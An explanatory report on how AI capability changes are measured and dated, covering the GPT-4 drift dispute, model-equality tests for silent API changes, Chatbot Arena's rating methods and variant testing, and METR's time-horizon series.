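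Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. On a test with only primes, the March version therefore appeared nearly perfect and the June version appeared to have lost the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor judged both versions equally bad at the task.

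Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version answered "composite" for nearly all the numbers, and giving that answer every time would score 50%.

The two tests used different composites, which may explain why the March figure seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score 84% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the same as GPT-4 in March. The match may be a coincidence, but a score of 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 could do more to test for primes than look at the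 last digit.

Much of the remaining fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. Chen and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. In March it did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it gave only a yes or no, in about four characters. They also ran the questions without that instruction.

| GPT-4 task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, asked for steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
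| Primes, not asked for steps | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting "happy numbers", asked for steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", not asked for steps | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code that runs as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code after removing surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without the request for steps, the fall on primes is 9 points instead of 33, and the result on happy numbers improves slightly.

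The June version wrapped its programs in marks that format them for display in a chat window, and these marks stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the fall in the pass rate from 52% to 10% became a rise from 52% to 70%. The improvement is uncertain because it amounts to nine more problems out of 50.

Formatting also produced a false upward jump. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The software around the model required answers in a set form. In the example Chen and colleagues examined, the March version found the right answer but put it in the wrong form, so the software returned an error. Someone who had only the two scores would have recorded a large gain in research ability within three months.

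Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which they attribute mainly to its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply afterwards. They found no evidence in the study that capabilities had declined. Epoch AI's index puts the June version 4.3 points below the March one, so a real decline is possible, but changes in behaviour can also affect the tests behind the index. To tell a loss of capability from a change in behaviour, a tester has to try several prompts on each version and extract the answers regardless of how they are presented. The distinction may not matter to a user whose software has stopped working.

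### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Chen and colleagues could compare two labelled versions, but users often have only a product name and remote access to a model that may change on any day. *ChatLog* (2023), an early response to this problem, records ChatGPT's dated answers to the same questions from 21 benchmarks, repeated every month and, for some questions, every day. The daily series can narrow the date of a change to a day, provided the change is larger than the ordinary variation between answers.

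A language model's answers can vary between runs even when its version has not changed. When Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, between 3% and 7% of the answers differed, which shows how much difference to expect without a version change. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects some ten answers to each from a reference, which can be the original model or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then collects the same number from the service today. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token, and it combines these counts into a distance:

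distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within today's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester records a change. When nothing has changed, the tester will still record a change about 5% of the time.

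Gao and colleagues measured how often the test caught changes they had made on purpose.

| Change | Detected |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark (median) | 77.4% |
| Brief further training on 1,000 examples | more than 50% |
| Llama-3 8B replaced by Llama-3.1 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B replaced by Llama-3.1 8B | 75% |
| Replacements outside the Llama family, among 13 models | 100% |

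The test was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Its result for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, two generations of Meta's models, matters most for dating capability jumps, because a silent upgrade would resemble the change from one to the other. A single test would miss one in four such upgrades.

Repeating the test narrows the date but adds false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, daily tests of an unchanged service would raise about 18 alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about one, if the days were independent. But the tester would then detect the Llama upgrade within its first two days only 58% of the time. A sensible compromise is to collect many more answers immediately after the first alarm.

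Gao and colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times, and flagged a service if at least half the tests found a difference. Eleven services met that threshold. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A benchmark score obtained through such a service may not reflect the performance of the model it is attributed to.

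*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On questions from a mathematics contest and a science test, one provider's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. A second method, which identifies models by characteristic features of their answers, gave broadly similar results. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

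A detected change is also not always a change in ability. In the data of Gao and colleagues, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap on a programming test. Some pairs differed greatly in wording but were almost equal in accuracy, often because both failed in different ways. The detection test can date a change, but measuring a jump in ability still requires scores from before and after it.

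### What stored answers can replace

Those scores are hard to recover once a version is no longer available. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months. Other models were never open to outsiders. Schaeffer and colleagues could test GPT-3 on new arithmetic problems, but for LaMDA they relied on answers that BIG-Bench had published, and for PaLM they had only the reported scores.

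Stored answers let a later researcher count wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, or strip the formatting from a program and run it again. Stored probabilities also let the researcher calculate a Brier score. Reported scores alone allow none of these corrections. Several researchers in these disputes published enough for others to check their work. Kosinski posted every model's responses, and Chen and colleagues released their prompts and answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor examine the prime-number test quickly. Gao and colleagues released a million answers from five models, and had collected samples from one company's services before the company closed them in August 2024.

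An archive of a model's answers covers only the questions people asked at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor needed access to the March version of GPT-4 to test it on composite numbers, and Ullman needed access to GPT-3.5 to test it on a story about a transparent bag. If those versions had already been withdrawn, the record would still suggest that GPT-4's arithmetic had collapsed and that GPT-3.5 had the social understanding of a nine-year-old.

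## Chatbot Arena ratings across model releases, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare language models. A visitor types any prompt, reads two models' answers side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The research organisation LMSYS opened it in April 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. They have kept votes from every year, so they can still rate models that developers have withdrawn.

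### From running updates to a joint fit

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard after one week and 4,700 votes. It rated nine models with running Elo updates, and the open model Vicuna-13B came first with a rating of 1169.

The running ratings varied considerably, so the operators shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results. In December 2023, with 130,000 votes, they switched to a joint Bradley-Terry fit, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes. The fit gives each model a single rating and counts a tie as half a win for each side. LMSYS estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap. It repeatedly resampled the votes with replacement, refitted the ratings, and measured how much they varied.

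By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. It showed some pairs of models more often than others. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. They also tested sandwich confidence intervals, which come from a formula and remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only roughly right. They preferred these to bootstrap intervals, which were wider in large samples, but the public leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025.

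A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. About 36% of Chatbot Arena votes are ties or "both are bad". If each of those counts as half a win, the stronger model wins about 46% of the votes outright and loses 18%.

The joint fit assumes that models don't change, so LMSYS stopped pooling the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Rated separately, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which gives the March version an expected score of 57% against the June version. The site had replaced the March version with the June version on 27 June, so LMSYS could not rule out that the voters had changed, or that the March version was rated higher because it had never faced newer models. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes its win rates had held up, which is fairly good evidence that people preferred it. The June version also scores lower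 on Epoch AI's index.

### Comparing models that never met

A model that left Chatbot Arena in 2023 has no votes against one that arrived in 2026, so the Bradley-Terry fit compares them through shared opponents, or through opponents of opponents. Suppose a 2023 model is followed by a chain of four later models, each rated 100 points above the one before. A 100-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1. The odds multiply along the chain, and 1.78 to the fourth power is about 10, so the fit puts the newest model 400 points above the oldest and predicts that it would score 91% in a direct matchup.

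No voter has tested that prediction. It can be right only if fewer than about 18% of voters would call the match a tie or reject both answers, because each of those votes gives the stronger model only half a win.

With 1,000 votes on each link, each 100-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points. If the errors are independent, the 400-point total has a standard error of 18 points, or a 95% interval of about 35 points either way. Real models share many opponents, so the fit can average over many chains and reduce this error. Errors in the same direction are worse because they add in full. If every link is 10 points too high, the total is 40 points too high regardless of the number of votes.

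If no votes connect two groups of models, or one group wins every vote between them, the fit cannot produce a finite estimate of the rating gap between the groups. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 votes among seven models of known strength. The fit recovered the right order when any two models could be paired, but misplaced the four weakest when only some pairings were possible.

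Retiring models makes such breaks more likely. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose, from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a second simulation, the four models had different strengths on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifted halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranks of all four. The rating of a model that left in 2023 is therefore based on that year's prompts, but the fit compares it with 2026 ratings as if the prompts had not changed.

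### Ratings that move while the models stay the same

The published ratings cannot be joined into one series. Vicuna-13B had 1169 points in May 2023, and the June version of GPT-4 had 1153 in December. The nine ratings in May average 999, so Vicuna's 1169 shows only that it was well above the average of a weak group of models, not that it was stronger than GPT-4. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sets that version of GPT-4 to 1000, which lowers its rating by 153 points without any change in the model.

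They also found that voters had become more likely to rate both answers as bad. They analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Controlling for the type of prompt and conversation lowered this only to 1.57 points. Among people who voted over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so new voters were not the only cause.

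Over the same 15 months, the average rating of the models in each month's matches rose by 245 points. A model drawn from the August 2024 matches would have an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of matches at the start and 20.6% at the end, so a record of user satisfaction alone would have shown no progress.

The stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that chose one answer over the other, stayed at about 66.5% in 2024. This stability preserves the ranking but not the size of the gaps, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu's fit counts every undecided vote as half a win. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, roughly the change they measured in 2024, a typical gap between two unchanged models shrinks from 82 points to 65. Rising standards among voters can therefore make steady progress look like a slowdown.

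To correct the rejection rate, they suggest keeping fixed models on the site as a reference. When they estimated each month's change from other models' matches and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

The operators have changed the calculation too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives the dates of these changes since July 2025.

| Date | Change |
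|---|---|
| July 2025 | Filtering repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes; new weights widen the intervals |
| September 2025 | A filter removes votes from people with anomalous voting patterns |
| January 2026 | Filters apply more consistently, with larger score changes where votes are few |
| May 2026 | Votes from converted direct chats join the fit |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards use only votes from 1 July onwards |

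In the May change, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and only their decisive votes count. A model that wins 66.5% of decisive votes leads by 119 points if only those votes count, but by 74 if 36.5% of all votes are undecided and are counted too. Adding decisive votes can therefore widen the gaps between ratings, much as pickier voters narrow them. Arena also corrected these votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat.

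A further correction deals with style, since voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout. It adds a term to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = A's rating − B's rating + b × (A's style − B's style).

"Style" stands for measurable features such as length and formatting, and the fit estimates b along with the ratings. An archived table on Hugging Face ranks an early 2025 version of xAI's Grok-3 first without the style correction and third with it. A series that switches between corrected and uncorrected ratings can show a jump or a fall caused only by the switch. The correction can also remove too much from better models' ratings if their answers are longer because they include more useful information.

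Arena separately scores agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and it adopted a fixed anchor for these scores in November 2026. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, it now ties them to a set of established models so that a score doesn't fall just because the field's average changes.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Before a release, developers can test several variants of a model on the site under false names and publish only one. Singh and colleagues collected matches from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them, though such answers can be wrong. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

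"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some models appeared in far more matches than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of matches, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Ten times as many votes make a rating's confidence interval about three times narrower. Weighting can correct the ratings for unequal exposure, but it can't make up for the precision lost by having fewer votes. Developers with more matches also receive more prompts to learn from.

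Choosing the best of several scores raises the published one, because the highest score is usually partly luck. In an invented example, a developer's January model has a true rating of 1300, and its models improve by 16 points a month, roughly the rise Chen, Zheng and Zhu found for the average model. By July, the developer's average variant has a true rating of 1396, which is on trend. If 36% of votes are undecided, the rating of a model tested against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 9 points after 1,000 votes and 5 after 3,000. The table shows how far above 1396 the best score is expected to be.

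| Variants tested | All identical, 1,000 votes each | All identical, 3,000 votes each | True ratings vary by 20 points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 | 32 |
| 27 | 18 | 10 | 41 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 | 46 |

If the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer that picks the highest-scoring of 27 different variants publishes a score of about 1437. The extra 41 points look like a jump of two and a half months' progress, even though the variants' average score improved at the old rate. If the developer picks from 27 variants at every later release, the extra gain does not repeat, and the record shows a level shift.

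Singh and colleagues simulated much larger effects, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Those figures imply standard deviations among variants of about 65 and 27 points. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new people vote. Its estimate agrees with the table for identical variants.

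Singh and colleagues ran only small tests on the Arena itself. They submitted the same Cohere model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is ordinary noise when the intervals are about 20 points either way. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

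Fresh votes remove the luck but not the true differences between variants. In the example with 27 differing variants, about 39 of the 41 extra points would remain. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped the developer find the model people like best. It is still a problem for dating jumps, because a developer that starts testing more variants will seem to have made faster progress. Singh and colleagues suspect that such testing also explains some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on the 20th, and another Gemini on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in the week between its two entries.

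Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately.

### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, above Grok-3's 1404 in the archived table. The downloadable model was a different version.

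The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. They also added the released version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked around 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

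The 1417 rating reflected voters' real preference for a different version of the model, so anyone who attached it to the downloadable version would have dated a large jump in open models to April 2025. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released model 132 points on the ECI, which put it 15th among 101 models at the time. Under the 2026 policy, Arena removes a model listed before release if the public version differs from the one it tested.

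### Preference and problem-solving

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model more generally. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the 30% and 70% copies did no better than the copy trained without Arena data, scoring 64.4% and 65.9% against its 66.5%.

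LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, judges answers on ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much the copies would have gained on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the site's, but a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for one trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment is stronger as evidence that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without gaining knowledge than as a measure of how many rating points the training adds.

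Chatbot Arena voters who cannot check a proof may choose the clearer one, and when two answers are both correct, they may choose based on tone. A rise in rating therefore needs support from a test with known correct answers before it can count as a jump in problem-solving.

### What the archive can support

The best public data end in August 2024. LMSYS released a log of 1.8 million matches that records the models, vote, time, language and a coded voter identifier for each match, but not the text. Researchers can use it to refit the ratings with one anchor for the whole period, leaving out undecided votes or prompts in some languages. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way, or roughly a month of progress at the pace of those years. With 10,000 votes, the interval is five or six points either way.

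Later vote data are partial. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* comes with 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. For the rest, the main source is Arena's archive of all its past leaderboards, which has versions with and without style correction for four of its ten categories. Arena's method of calculating these ratings changed over time, so comparing two models within one leaderboard is safer than comparing ratings from two dates. Like the Swedish chess list, a late leaderboard puts old and new versions on one scale, but the retired models' ratings still come from old votes.

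A gain of 100 points, about six months of progress at the 2023–24 rate, would be much larger than the random error and the luck of choosing among variants. It would be good evidence of a jump in preference if it appeared with and without style correction and in votes cast after release. A gain of 20 or 30 points would not be good evidence, because a different mix of votes or a better choice of variant could produce it.

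The date of a capability jump needs a source other than the leaderboard, because Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes and the delay differs between leaderboards. Mistral Medium 3.5 joined the text leaderboard on 4 June 2026 and the agent leaderboard on 6 August, so the same version would give two dates for one gain. Release dates avoid this problem but give only an upper bound on when the capability appeared. By April 2025 the operators had run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models, according to Arena (2025). Those votes could narrow the date of a jump, but Singh and colleagues found that the operators remove private matches from the data they publish.

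## Testing old and new models on the same tasks: METR's time horizon, 2025 to 2026

METR ran old and new models on the same tasks, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on old votes to rate withdrawn models. METR expressed each model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The series runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but METR had to use substitutes for some old models and changed the tasks while building the series.

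### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a second or two, and the longest takes about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

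Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Each task in a large group of similar ones counts for less, so that no group dominates the fit.

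Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The task length rises by a factor of 16 and the odds fall by the same factor, so β is 1. Quadrupling the length from 15 minutes to one hour therefore reduces the odds from 4 to 1 to even, which makes the 50% horizon one hour and the 80% horizon 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

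Among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

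### Carrying the series back to GPT-2

METR's original tasks took people at least a minute, and models older than GPT-4 failed nearly all of them. To extend the series backwards, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, without looking at how AI models did on them.

| Point in the series | Model tested | Score on the short tasks | Score on the main set of longer tasks |
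|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 40% | Entered as 0% |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | The original version | 98% | 23% |

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well. They plotted the results at the original models' release dates. One of these substitutes, davinci-002, is a different model from text-davinci-002, the January 2022 model in Kosinski's theory-of-mind tests. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the software that the longer tasks required, so Kwa and colleagues entered scores of zero for it on those tasks.

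The zeros are a safe guess, because the much stronger davinci-002 also scored zero, and leaving out the zeros barely changed the results. The stand-ins are less certain. If davinci-002 was better than the original GPT-3, the series shows an ability in 2020 that came later. METR also had few tasks near GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds, which falls between the short set and most of the longer tasks.

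In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa replies that whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds makes little difference to the long-run trend. The paper puts GPT-2 at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes, a rise of nearly 12 doublings. If GPT-2's horizon were 0.5 seconds, the rise would be nearly 14 doublings and the average doubling time about a seventh shorter. That error is modest over six years, but an error of two doublings between neighbouring models would look like a jump of more than a year's progress.

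### The doubling time and the pace since 2024

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

Individual horizons are much less certain, and the true value could typically be a factor of two higher or lower. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The overlap overstates the uncertainty in comparing them, because both models took the same tasks, and an unusually hard set would lower both horizons. But METR says that sharing tasks makes comparisons between models only "a bit" more precise, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model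 is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The trend already looked faster towards the end. Using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 172 days, within the margin of error of the long-run figure. An early analysis of 2024 models alone gave about three months. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster pace because only seven frontier models dated from 2024 and 2025. They called for a formal test of whether the slope had changed, which Epoch AI later ran. The tasks were sparse too. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 that take between one and four hours, the range the frontier passed through in 2025.

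Errors in the human times can also create a false acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public projects. Annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks marked as taking under 15 minutes. Such underestimates shorten the weaker models' horizons and make the trend steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, the horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but less than fivefold on METR's own tasks.

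### New tasks for the same models

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR also revised the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old values.

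| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, with old values before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became faster mainly because METR revised its estimates for existing models. The estimated horizon of the November 2023 GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The ratio between them rose from 34 to 89, although neither model had changed. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone fell from about 4.8 months to 3.8.

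METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which helps separate the effect of changing the tasks from the effect of changing the software. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
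| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's horizon is about 10 times as long as GPT-4o's with the original tasks and software, and about 24 times as long with the new ones. The new tasks nearly double the ratio with either software, while the switch to Inspect raises it by only about a quarter. Some of the change is noise, but most of it clearly comes from the tasks.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and are better overall. The combined series switches from the old set to the new one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The March 2023 GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 30 seconds, so the gain between them shrank from about elevenfold to about sevenfold.

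People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks while being timed, and METR estimated how long the other 26 would take them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, points out that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were twice the true values, correcting them could remove up to one of the six and a half doublings in time horizon between the November 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

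### Running out of hard tasks

By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 11 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 89 days and 16 months if it doubles every 131 days.

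The upper end is so high because few tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. In a hypothetical example, a set has ten 16-hour tasks, which are its longest, and a model solves 80% of the four-hour tasks. The table shows the task length at which a curve through the model's success rates on the four-hour and 16-hour tasks reaches 50%.

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
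| 6 of 10 | 28 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 141 hours |
| 8 of 10 | No limit, because the curve is flat |

Solving one more task can move the estimate from 28 hours to 141. The lower bound is more reliable because the model's results on shorter tasks support it. Without failures on longer tasks to bring the estimate down, the results can show that a version improved by at least a certain amount, but not how large the jump was.

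The precision of a time horizon estimate depends mostly on how many different tasks are used, and less on how often each is run. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. The 14½-hour figure probably predates March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

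METR found that other analysis choices also change Opus 4.6's horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because they include a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improves the model's record. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

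Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. The formula for jump size gives about five months against the 207-day trend, a little over two months against the 131-day trend, and one month against the 89-day trend. All three jumps are well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This scale therefore can't settle the dispute over whether Mythos was a jump. Mythos's 80% horizon, about four hours, is still within the range of the tasks, but 80% horizons are more sensitive to the choice of curve.

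Later in 2026, METR's page still listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it carried a warning not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the series as having ended with Mythos. Extending it would require much longer tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find someone willing to do it.

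### Tidy tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or mistakes that cannot be undone. Each additional kind lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. But progress was similar on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

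This suggests that tidy tasks overstate how much a model can do, but not how fast it improves. The evidence doesn't extend to very messy work, because no task scored above 8 out of 16. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Automatic scoring can also miss faults that matter in practice. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

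The writer Ramez Naam made a stronger version of this objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026, using data OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. On the companies' internal research and engineering work, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

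Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR. METR's four-hour figure for Mythos is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, though the models differ.

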